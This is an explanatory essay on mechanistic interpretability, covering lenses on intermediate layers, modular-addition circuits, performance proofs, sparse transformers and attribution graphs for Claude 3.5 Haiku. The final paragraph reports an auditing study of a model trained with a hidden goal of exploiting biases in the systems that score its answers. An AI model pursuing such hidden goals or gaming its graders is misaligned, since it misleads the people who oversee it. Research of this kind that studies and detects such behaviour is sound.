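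Italy: 2 + 2 = 4

Rome: 2 + 0 = 2

France: 0 + 2 = 2

Neither mechanism identifies the answer by itself, but together they give "Italy" the highest score. This retrieval is more complicated than a single path from the athlete's name to the sport, but researchers can describe each contribution and check its effect on the scores. Nobody managed to do this for the neurons in the lookup.

Nanda and colleagues therefore recommend treating the lookup as a black box and studying how later layers use its results. They acknowledge that without knowing how the early MLP layers work, it is hard to be sure of finding all the facts those layers add. Their account is also based on a single type of fact, and they expect more complex recall, such as questions that combine several facts, to work differently.

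### Reading intermediate layers as words

For later layers, researchers can also use the model's own vocabulary. The logit lens takes the residual stream h at an intermediate layer and applies the unembedding to it as if it came from the last layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h))

where W is the unembedding, "norm" rescales the vector, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words. The method works fairly well in late layers, because most of the stream there carries over to the end. In earlier layers, the network may represent a concept in a different direction from the one the unembedding expects, so the list is often meaningless.

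In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) try to correct for this. They measure how a small change to the stream at a given layer affects the final stream, at that position and at later ones, and average the effect over a thousand prompts. This gives a matrix J for each layer, and the corrected lens is

J-lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

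The logit lens is the special case of the J-lens in which J leaves h unchanged. In the last several layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two lenses agree closely. In earlier layers, the J-lens often gives sensible words where the logit lens doesn't, although Gurnee and colleagues also found the logit lens useful in practice.

Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. They applied the J-lens partway through the word "crookedly". The top words were first "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine" in later layers, and then "seven". In the last few layers, the lens showed the rest of the word the model was copying. They found that another method, the tuned lens, which fits each layer's readout to the model's final predictions, tends to skip intermediate steps like "nine" and go straight to the output.

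The readouts are easier to interpret in the middle of Sonnet 4.5 than in its early layers. On a scale where 0 is the first layer and 100 is the last, they are mostly noise up to about layer 38. From there to about layer 92, they show concepts that often stay the same over several tokens and may appear in neither the prompt nor the output. After that, they mainly show the next token.

But the lens accounts for only a small part of what the middle layers contain. The directions it picks out never explain more than 10% of the variation in activations. Gurnee and colleagues split concept vectors into a part made up of these directions, which had 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. They asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then replaced one part of that sport's vector with the same part of another sport's vector. Swapping the small part put the new sport among the model's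 top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

The readable part therefore matters for what the model reports, but less for some other tasks. When the researchers suppressed it heavily, the model failed almost completely at questions that require several steps of unwritten reasoning, but its ability to classify the sentiment of a text hardly changed. So someone using only the J-lens could follow the steps of unwritten reasoning without learning how Sonnet 4.5 classifies sentiment.

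### Is depth the cause?

We can compare different methods on the same layer to find out whether depth itself makes layers hard to understand. Layer 10 of GPT-2 XL looks nearly opaque when we describe its neurons, but much clearer when we search for directions that fit a description. A layer of Sonnet 4.5 can look meaningless through the logit lens but be readable through the J-lens. In these cases, some of the apparent difficulty comes from the method. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of what to explain (neurons, features or circuits) as a hypothesis to test, which seems wise before calling any layer hard to understand.

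Computations at a similar depth can also differ in how hard they are to explain. The early layers of Pythia-70M contain features that respond to the letter W, and the early layers of Pythia 2.8B, a larger model with the same kind of architecture, contain the athlete lookup. The lookup is much harder to explain because it depends on many unrelated facts. If a network stored the same facts in its last layers, they would presumably be just as hard to explain neuron by neuron.

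The noise in the first third of Sonnet 4.5 could also come from the method. Gurnee and colleagues say that the J-lens may miss content that is present there. The lookup in Pythia 2.8B gives this possibility some support, because a simple classifier could read an athlete's sport about a fifth of the way through that network. But the classifier only had to distinguish three sports, while the J-lens ranks the whole vocabulary.

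One experiment on Sonnet 4.5 suggests that depth also matters in its own right. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the name of a country in a sentence with a mixture of the embeddings for two countries, A and B:

mixture = (1 − α) · B + α · A

They then measured, without using the J-lens, how close the activations at each layer were to those for A and those for B. In the early layers, the activations moved gradually from B to A as α increased. From around layer 38, they stayed close to B and then switched abruptly to A. For example, a mixture of 60% France and 40% Spain might look like a blend in an early layer and almost entirely like France in a later one. A description such as "the sentence is about France" would then fit the later layer better than the early one, whichever method a researcher used to find it.

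## Small networks that can be explained completely

InceptionV1 and the language models discussed so far are too large for anyone to test an explanation on every possible input. Some researchers have therefore trained networks small enough to check exhaustively. They can follow the computation from input to output, measure what their explanation leaves out, and find out whether it matters.

### Adding numbers on a clock face

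*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a small transformer trained to add two numbers modulo 113. Counting starts again from 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network has one attention layer and one MLP layer with 512 neurons. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually got nearly all the others right.

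The network adds numbers by rotating around a circle. The steps are easier to follow on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 gives 2:

1. The embedding turns each number into an angle and stores the angle's cosine and sine. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270° (cosine 0, sine −1) and 5 becomes 150° (cosine −0.87, sine 0.5).
2. The attention and MLP layers add the angles with two trigonometric identities:

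cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

3. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, or 2 o'clock. To read off the answer, the last set of weights gives each possible answer, at angle z, the score

cos(x + y − z) = cos(x + y) cos z + sin(x + y) sin z

The score is 1 for 2 o'clock, 0.87 for 3 o'clock and −1 for 8 o'clock, so 2 wins.

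With 113 numbers on the circle, the right answer would beat its neighbours by only about 0.002. The network avoids this problem by using five circles at once. On each one, a step from one number to the next covers 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times the smallest angle, 360°/113. The right answer scores 1 on every circle, which makes 5 in total if the circles have equal weight. An answer that is too high by one scores

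0.71 − 0.37 − 0.65 − 0.69 − 0.97 = −1.97

Nanda and colleagues checked these steps against the network's weights and activations. They broke the embedding down into waves and found that only six of the 56 possible frequencies were significant, and that later parts of the network used five of the six. Ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of these five frequencies, reproduced the weights from the MLP neurons to the output with an error below 0.55%. The sines and cosines of a + b accounted for between 93% and 98% of the variation in the MLP activations along the corresponding ten directions, as step 2 predicts.

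Ablation gave similar results. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores sharply raised the loss (the measure of error that training reduces). Removing everything except the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. The loss was already tiny, so this improvement has no practical importance, but it suggests that the unexplained remainder wasn't helping the network to add. Nobody could show the same for the long tail of small weights in InceptionV1's curve detectors.

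The explanation also helped the researchers understand how the network had learned. For thousands of rounds of training, it got the training pairs right and most other pairs wrong, and then its accuracy on the other pairs rose suddenly. Freeborn cites this switch from memorising to a general method. Because Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the final method used, they could test for it in earlier versions of the network. The method had developed gradually, well before the sudden rise, which came as weight decay removed the memorised answers.

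### The same embedding, a different algorithm

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that other small transformers add differently. In these networks, the attention layer always gives the two numbers equal weight, so it can only average them. The embedding still places the numbers on circles, and the average is the midpoint between their two points. For 9 and 5, the midpoint lies at 210°, halfway between 270° and 150°. The MLP layer doubles this angle to 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock again.

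This "pizza" method has a weakness that the "clock" method lacks. The midpoint of 9 and 3 is the centre of the clock, which has no direction, so there is no angle to double. More generally, at frequency k the score for an answer c is

|cos(k(a − b)/2)| · cos(k(a + b − c))

The first factor is close to zero when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle. In the clock method, the scores don't depend on a − b.

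A researcher who had explained only the embedding would find numbers arranged on circles in both kinds of network. They could predict that later layers would use the angles, but not whether those layers would rotate one number by the other's angle or double the angle of the midpoint between them. They also couldn't predict which sums would be difficult for the network.

### The black box in the middle

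Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that the MLP layer was still a black box, although Nanda and colleagues had written that they had fully reverse engineered the algorithm. Earlier researchers had described the layer's inputs and outputs but had not explained how its neurons turn one into the other. For the pizza method, they had confirmed, by trying every input, that the layer doubles angles.

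Yip and colleagues explained this step in pizza networks that add modulo 59. Each neuron mainly uses one frequency k and has its own phase φ, an angle that shifts its response around the circle. The neuron's output weights are also periodic, with a phase almost exactly twice φ. Since the phases are spread roughly evenly around the circle, adding up the neurons approximates the integral

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

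where φ runs from −π to π. This is like estimating the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles, with one neuron for each rectangle. The right-hand side contains the doubled angle that the pizza method needs.

When the researchers tried every input, the sum over neurons differed from the integral by only 3% to 5%. When they relied on the explanation alone instead, they could prove only that the error was below a limit of 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. The errors from overlaps and gaps between the rectangles partly cancel, but the researchers didn't know how to calculate this cancellation efficiently.

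The pizza formula also fitted the network's output scores less well than the clock formula, accounting for 86% of the variation instead of 98%. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a weaker signal in the neurons at twice their main frequency. This signal compensates for the pizza method's weakness by raising the right answer's score when the two numbers are nearly opposite. Researchers had considered modular addition one of their best-understood cases, yet it contained an unexplained layer, and the main account of that layer still missed something that affected the answers.

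The explanation fits some networks better than others. In 100 of the 151 trained networks, every neuron's input had the same main frequency as its output, as the explanation requires.

Modular multiplication seemed harder to explain. When researchers looked for waves in networks trained on it, they found nearly every frequency, which suggested a messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* attributes this to the choice of waves. If P is prime, every number from 1 to P − 1 is a power of a single number, modulo P. For P = 7 that number can be 3, since 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³ modulo 7 (27 leaves a remainder of 6). Multiplying 2 by 6 then only requires adding the exponents:

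3² × 3³ = 3⁵ = 243, which leaves a remainder of 5

According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the networks use this trick. When we order the numbers by their exponents instead of their size, only a few frequencies remain, and we can see that the network adds as before. Much of the apparent difficulty came from the method of analysis, as it did with some layers of language models.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

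An explanation that covers the whole network can also support a guarantee about its performance. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks get 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences right.

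The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers. Increasing a number by one multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so when attention is split between 30 and 31, 31 gets about 77% of it. The head then copies each number to the output in proportion to the attention it gets. A direct path that bypasses the head carries the last number in the sequence to the output, but has almost no effect on the answer.

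To turn this into a proof, Gross and colleagues used the weights to calculate a minimum accuracy that the network is certain to reach. They assumed that anything the explanation doesn't cover takes the values that would reduce accuracy most. As in the invented example of the 6-point lead for "dog", a sequence counts as correct only if the rest of the network can't overturn the right answer's lead, but here the researchers could calculate the limits on the rest of the network's effect. Any other sequence counts as wrong, even if the network gets it right.

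| What the proof uses | Proven minimum accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the mechanism (it tries every sequence) | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| The division into separate paths, and the fact that order hardly matters | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also the way attention increases with the size of a number | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Also simple approximations of the attention pattern and the direct path | 61.0% | 2 million |

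Understanding more about a network makes a shorter proof of its accuracy possible, but the accuracy that can be proven falls. It needn't fall if the explanation is perfectly accurate. It falls here because the researchers' simplifications differ slightly from the real network, and they have to assume in the proof that every difference reduces accuracy as much as possible. In networks where the simplified attention pattern was closer to the real one, the proven accuracy was higher for a proof of the same length.

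A single poorly understood component can ruin the guarantee. In one proof, Gross and colleagues replaced the direct path with a simple approximation and then had to put an upper limit on the effect of what this left out. With a limit that took some of the structure of the weights into account, they proved an accuracy of 63.3%. With a general-purpose limit based only on the size of the remainder, they proved 0.0003%, or about 57 sequences out of 16.8 million. The second figure was so low because the researchers hadn't used what they knew about the direct path, which barely affects the real network.

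An explanation of the attention pattern alone would do even worse. It would not rule out that the network always copies the wrong numbers to the output, so one could not prove any accuracy above zero.

These proofs are most useful when there are too many inputs to test. Gross and colleagues also trained networks to pick the largest of 20 numbers. Trying every sequence would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, but the second type of proof in the table took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 88.4%.

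A low proven accuracy doesn't always mean that an explanation is poor, since someone might find a better proof from the same explanation, so it is fairer to compare several explanations of the same networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) compares explanations of networks trained to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the ways of reordering four objects. Earlier researchers had interpreted these networks in different ways. A more complete interpretation that combines parts of theirs gave shorter proofs of higher accuracy. This is better evidence for an explanation than its plausibility, because an explanation that leaves out something important gives measurably worse proofs.

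### Thousands of explanations for one network

Proving that an explanation is accurate doesn't show that it is the only one that fits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for rival explanations in networks small enough that they could list the candidates. Their main example has two middle layers of three neurons each and computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

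The researchers first listed every circuit that connects the inputs to the output and ran each one with the rest of the network removed. Of these, 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these 85 circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fits the neuron's inputs and activations. Each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

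For example, suppose a neuron's activation is x + y, so it can be 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if we count both 1 and 2 as "true", and AND if we count only 2 as "true". Both interpretations fit its activations, and each can be part of a different account of how the network computes XOR.

The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons whose activations could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps. A match passed only if intervening on a step in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network always gave the same output. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

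When Méloux and colleagues widened the middle layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations found by starting with circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. Large language models perform many tasks, so they may have fewer rival explanations than we would expect from their size, but nobody can list the candidates to check.

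Partial explanations seem more vulnerable to this problem than complete ones. A circuit that can compute XOR on its own may not be what produces the output when the whole network runs. If an explanation also had to account for the other components, none of the 85 circuits could count as the entire mechanism. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard of this kind, under which an explanation covers all of the network's states and gives a causal reason for omitting any component. When they varied the network's size, they counted only circuits that left out more than 30% of its components, so the largest totals are for explanations that are partial in this sense.

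Including every component wouldn't settle how to interpret the neuron that computes x + y, though. For that, we would have to describe all three of its values instead of sorting them into "true" and "false". Many of the 45,543 interpretations probably differ only in how they sort values like these. The account of modular addition is less ambiguous in this way because it predicts the actual values of sines and cosines. Researchers could also tell the clock and pizza methods apart by checking whether the output scores depend on a − b.

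In one experiment, Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, then examined only its last few layers. They found 3,209 circuits that reproduced the output of these layers. A perfect explanation of the earlier layers wouldn't help to choose between the circuits, since they all receive the same activations and produce the same output.

How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Any of these circuits can be used to predict the network's answers, but repairing the network requires knowing which neurons it relies on, and the rival explanations identify different ones.

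### Training larger models to be simpler

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to get explanations this detailed from language models. The OpenAI team trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to zero, instead of deciphering an ordinary model. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the model. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

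The team tested the models on 20 simple tasks that require choosing between two continuations. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it while the rest of the model was fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

In one task, the model has to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and similar small units) and nine connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. Unlike the explanation of InceptionV1's curve detectors, this one extends to the output.

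Gao and colleagues also removed only the circuit's few nodes from the full model, and the model's performance on the task collapsed. This partly answers the worry about rival circuits. If a completely separate circuit could do the same job, the model should have kept working.

Studying another circuit led the team to a failure they might otherwise have missed. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, the model detects open brackets and averages this signal over all the text so far. If each open bracket counts as 1, two in 10 tokens average 0.2, but two in 40 tokens average only 0.05, less than the 0.1 from one bracket in 10 tokens. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a simple one. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A researcher who could explain only the bracket detectors would have had no reason to expect this, because the mistake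 comes from the averaging, which happens in a later step.

These explanations are complete only for particular tasks. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them. The components of the bracket circuit have hundreds of connections, and the team doubted that anyone could trace that circuit without already knowing the task. They also hand-picked circuits that looked simple. For more complex tasks, they found that several nodes often represent one concept together and have other functions as well.

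*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) addresses this limitation by trying to explain single weights without choosing a task beforehand, since one weight can have different roles in many circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained this way, which isn't true of ordinary models.

The main obstacle is computing power. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much of it as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never match the most capable ones. The team also hasn't managed to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They acknowledge a more basic possibility, that capable models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

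To learn about ordinary models, the team trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other type. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. Both experiments used models with only four layers, and translating one signal successfully doesn't show that the two models do the rest of the computation in the same way.

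For the largest models, Gao and colleagues suggest deliberately explaining only part of their behaviour. Researchers could train a sparse model, connected to a large model by bridges, on a narrow set of important cases, such as those involving deception or refusal.

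## Claude 3.5 Haiku: explanations that work for some prompts

OpenAI's sparse transformers have readable circuits because the researchers trained them to be sparse, which took far more compute than usual. In March 2025, a team at Anthropic published a method for explaining ordinary models and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model the company had released in October 2024. For a single prompt, the team produces an "attribution graph", a diagram of the features behind the model's next token and their effects on each other. A good graph runs from the words of the prompt through all the layers to the answer, whereas the account of the curve neurons in InceptionV1 stops partway. But the graph explains only part of what the model does with that one prompt.

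### Building a readable stand-in

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, begin by training a substitute for the model's MLP layers. The substitute is a transcoder, like those in Gemma Scope 2, but a "cross-layer" one. Each of its features takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones. The predicted output of layer 3, for example, is

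ŷ₃ = W₁₃a₁ + W₂₃a₂ + W₃₃a₃

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the feature activations at the first three layers and each W is a table of learned weights. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a "replacement model", whose errors can build up from layer to layer. For each prompt, the researchers correct these errors by adding back whatever the transcoder got wrong as fixed "error nodes", which affect later features but have no inputs. They also fix the attention patterns (how much each position in the text takes from each earlier one) at their values in the original model. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as Haiku, but this isn't evidence for the explanation, because the error nodes would guarantee it however bad the features were.

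With these parts fixed, one feature's effect on another is a simple product. If feature s has activation aₛ, then

contribution of s to t = aₛ × w(s → t)

where the weight w adds up all the routes from s to t that don't pass through another feature. The contributions to a feature add up to its total input.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections. The researchers keep the nodes and connections that most influence the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes may still remain, so the researchers group similar features by hand and look for the main paths.

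Features were easiest to label near the two ends of the network. Many early features respond to particular tokens, and many late ones make particular tokens more likely. The more abstract features in the middle took more work to label, so features in these models don't simply get harder to describe with depth.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the method to study how Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might first retrieve the state and then its capital.

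The graph suggests it does some of both. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals. Both groups then activate features that promote "Austin". But the Dallas features also connect directly to "Austin", bypassing Texas.

All of this describes the replacement model. In Craver's terms, it is only a how-possibly model of Haiku until there is evidence that Haiku works the same way. The researchers tested this by changing groups of features inside Haiku itself, usually by setting their activations to a negative multiple of the original value.

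| Step in the graph | Result of the intervention | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas → Texas | Inhibiting Dallas weakened Texas but hardly affected "say a capital" | Confirmed, though the test may be trivial |
| "capital" → "say a capital" | Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but hardly affected Texas | Confirmed, though the test may be trivial |
| Texas and "say a capital" → "say Austin" | Inhibiting Dallas or "capital" also weakened "say Austin" | Confirmed as a knock-on effect |
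| Texas determines which capital Haiku names | Replacing Texas with California changed the answer to "Sacramento" | Confirmed in the output |
| Dallas → "Austin" directly | | Inferred from the graph |

The first two tests may be trivial. Lindsey and colleagues apply a change up to a chosen layer, and before that layer the direct effect of one feature on another has to match the graph because the same weights determine both. They therefore rely most on effects on the model's answer.

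The swap with California is the most convincing of these tests, because random damage to the network might well stop it from answering "Austin" but would hardly ever make it answer "Sacramento". The team found the California features in a separate graph, for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas.

The tests provide less evidence about how much each step normally matters. Ameisen and colleagues report that setting features to zero often isn't enough to change an answer, so they have to push the features well outside their usual range. They suspect this is because the features capture only part of each mechanism. We can therefore be fairly confident that Haiku uses Texas as an intermediate step here, but we don't know how much it relies on that step compared with the shortcut.

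### How much the graphs miss

The researchers measured how much their replacement models miss. For a smaller research model with 18 layers, the uncorrected replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement would presumably be higher on easier text. The transcoder's normalised error in reproducing the MLP outputs was 21.7% for Haiku and about 11.5% for the smaller model.

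They also measure how much of an answer depends on error nodes. They ignore whether each connection is positive or negative, scale the inputs to every node so that they add up to 1, and trace the influence backwards. Each path ends at either a token of the prompt or an error node. Suppose an answer gets 90% of its input from features and the rest from error nodes, and those features get 80% of theirs from the prompt and the rest from error nodes. The share of influence that goes back to the prompt is then

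0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

In one graph, where the 18-layer model completed "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", this share was 0.61. The other 39% of the influence came from error nodes, which nobody can interpret. A more lenient score, which gives credit for each important node whose inputs are mostly explained, was 0.80 for the same graph. Both scores are for this single example.

Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals. The researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features, because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

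Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own judgement, and the figure might differ for a random sample of what people ask Haiku. They say that even in the successful cases they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

In a graph that reaches the output, long chains from the first layers to the last can also be less reliable than links between features a few layers apart. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes to the 18-layer model and to its corrected replacement, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The differences grew with each further layer.

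The layers in a graph don't always match the layers where the model does the computation, either. When the researchers trained a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" contained a path of seven Copenhagen features. With the cross-layer transcoder, these became features in layer 1 that contribute to many later layers. The second graph is easier to read, but it leaves out a process in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. If the original model works this way, the second graph misrepresents how the model reaches its answer.

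### What fixed attention leaves out

An attention head selects earlier positions and copies information from them. An attribution graph can show what the head copied, but not why it selected those positions.

This can remove the most interesting part of an explanation. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". According to the graph, this is because "Sally" appears earlier in the text. But "sad" also appears earlier, and the graph doesn't show why the model copied "Sally" instead. It did so because certain attention heads attend to the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, here "Aunt".

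The gap is more serious when researchers don't already know the mechanism. Asked to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options, Haiku correctly answered "B". The graph traced this answer to a feature active just after the letter B in the question, but didn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. The team then found three features that seem to mark correct answers and showed that they matter, but how attention uses them is still largely conjecture. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many cases this limitation makes the graphs "essentially useless". The explanation by Elhage and colleagues had nearly the opposite gap, in the MLP layers.

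In principle, researchers can explain a head's choice with the same features. A head scores each earlier position using

score = xᵀMy

where x and y are the activations at the current and earlier positions, and M is a fixed matrix from the head's weights. If x and y are each a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. One pair might be "the current word is Aunt" and "the previous word was Aunt". The difficulty is the number of pairs. With 235 active features at each position, a single head could have

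235 × 235 = 55,225

pairs to consider for just two positions, and information about one concept may be spread over several heads.

Within months, Anthropic's team took up this problem in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which explains attention patterns by interactions between features and adds the results to attribution graphs. Outside Anthropic, Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for the low-dimensional signals that one part of a model writes and an attention head reads when it selects a token. In 2026, Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and circuits, announced a tool from the OpenMOSS group that includes attention in its graphs.

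Another approach is to replace the attention layers with something more readable. Researchers writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread tried this with "multitoken transcoders", in which each feature has its own attention pattern. But these patterns are combinations of the original heads' patterns, so the method can clarify what moves between positions without explaining why the original heads selected those positions.

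The problem remains open. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) says that tools for understanding why a model attends to a particular token are lacking, and proposes one that breaks an attention head's scores into a few interpretable components. Some of these concern "binding", or which items in a text belong together. That could help with the multiple-choice question, where the model has to connect "B" with "1945". Researchers are also still developing basic tools, such as the interactive viewer for attention heads that Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present in *HeadVis*.

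### From one prompt to others

Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected replacement model to a local approximation of a curve. The line 6x − 9 is a good substitute for x² near x = 3. At 3.1 it gives 9.6, and the true value is 9.61. At 10 it gives 51 instead of 100. Similarly, a graph fits its own prompt, but another prompt has different attention patterns and errors, so we can't infer from the fit how well the same account would work there.

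Researchers therefore have to check separately whether a mechanism recurs on other prompts. The clearest success is a feature from the graph for 36 + 59, which is active when Haiku adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The feature was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In one citation, Haiku had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal whose volumes count from 1959, which is 1995 (36 + 1959). When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as they expected.

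Here, an explanation of one prompt correctly predicted something about a very different one. But addition is an unusually favourable case, because the team could check each feature on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. They had mislabelled some features when they relied on ordinary text, and even here some predictions failed. Inhibiting the feature for the 6 in 36 + 59 produced 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, inhibiting the feature for the 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91.

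Most concepts are harder to follow from prompt to prompt. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups that seemed to work across languages, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. The main steps were similar, but the features that mattered varied.

Features can also be too specific to show what prompts have in common. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. The model may use the same mechanism in each case while the transcoder divides it among different features. Lindsey's team therefore treats the generality it finds as a lower bound.

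In a study of rhyming, Haiku was given a first line ending in "grab it". It activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before writing the second line. Inhibiting the "rabbit" features there led it to write a different second line, ending in "habit". In a sample of 25 other poems, activating the feature for either "rabbit" or "green" made the next line end with the chosen word 70% of the time.

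This result is good evidence that a planned word can shape a line in many poems. It doesn't show that Haiku normally plans its lines this way, since the researchers supplied the plan. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features. Finding a mechanism in a graph is therefore much stronger evidence than failing to find one.

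Researchers sometimes need a second prompt to explain a model's response to the first. Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. When someone asks about Michael Jordan, the declining features are inactive, so the graph for that prompt omits them, even though their suppression helps explain why Haiku answers. Researchers found these features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin".

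Connections that hold for every prompt would be better, and the transcoder does provide fixed weights between its features. But because millions of features share the residual stream, many large weights connect features that are never active together, so these weights have no effect. Filtering them out helped, especially for addition, but the researchers still found most of the connections hard to understand. They describe their graphs as only "locally valid".

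The Dallas graph establishes that Haiku can retrieve a capital in two steps, and the Oakland graph suggests that it does the same for closely related questions. The Dallas graph doesn't establish that Haiku answers two-step questions this way in general, and Lindsey's team notes that earlier research found such reasoning in language models in some cases but not others. The team calls its case studies "existence proofs", which seems about right.

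### Checks by other researchers

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat these experiments on Haiku, because the company hasn't released the model's weights. Other researchers can test the method on open models, using tools Anthropic released in May 2025. In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues published replications and extensions with researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode. Lin (2025) announced in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* that people could also run interventions on Neuronpedia's website, which lets them test a graph as well as view it.

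Replications are most useful when researchers already understand the mechanism. The company Goodfire chose the "greater-than" mechanism, which Hanna and colleagues had described in GPT-2 in 2023. Goodfire concluded that cross-layer transcoders can find interesting structure with little guidance, but saw hints that sparse models may divide a mechanism into parts differently. As in the Copenhagen example, a readable graph may not follow the original model's steps.

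Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic accept that they can't guarantee the replacement model uses the same mechanisms as Haiku. They argue that a method, like a microscope, is best judged by the discoveries it leads to. The comparison is limited, because people have to be able to tell which discoveries are real. The researchers say many of their findings surprised them, but they hadn't registered their predictions in advance or made a blind comparison with other methods.

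One reader of Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, hoped to see the method used where there is more external validation, such as hard auditing games. In these games, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another tries to find it. Lindsey and colleagues did study a model with a planted goal. It had learned to satisfy known biases in the systems that score models' answers, including a bias towards chocolate in recipes. When it recommended chocolate for soup, the graph linked the answer only weakly to features for these biases, and most of the influence came by other routes. Inhibiting the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables". This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew which biases to look for.

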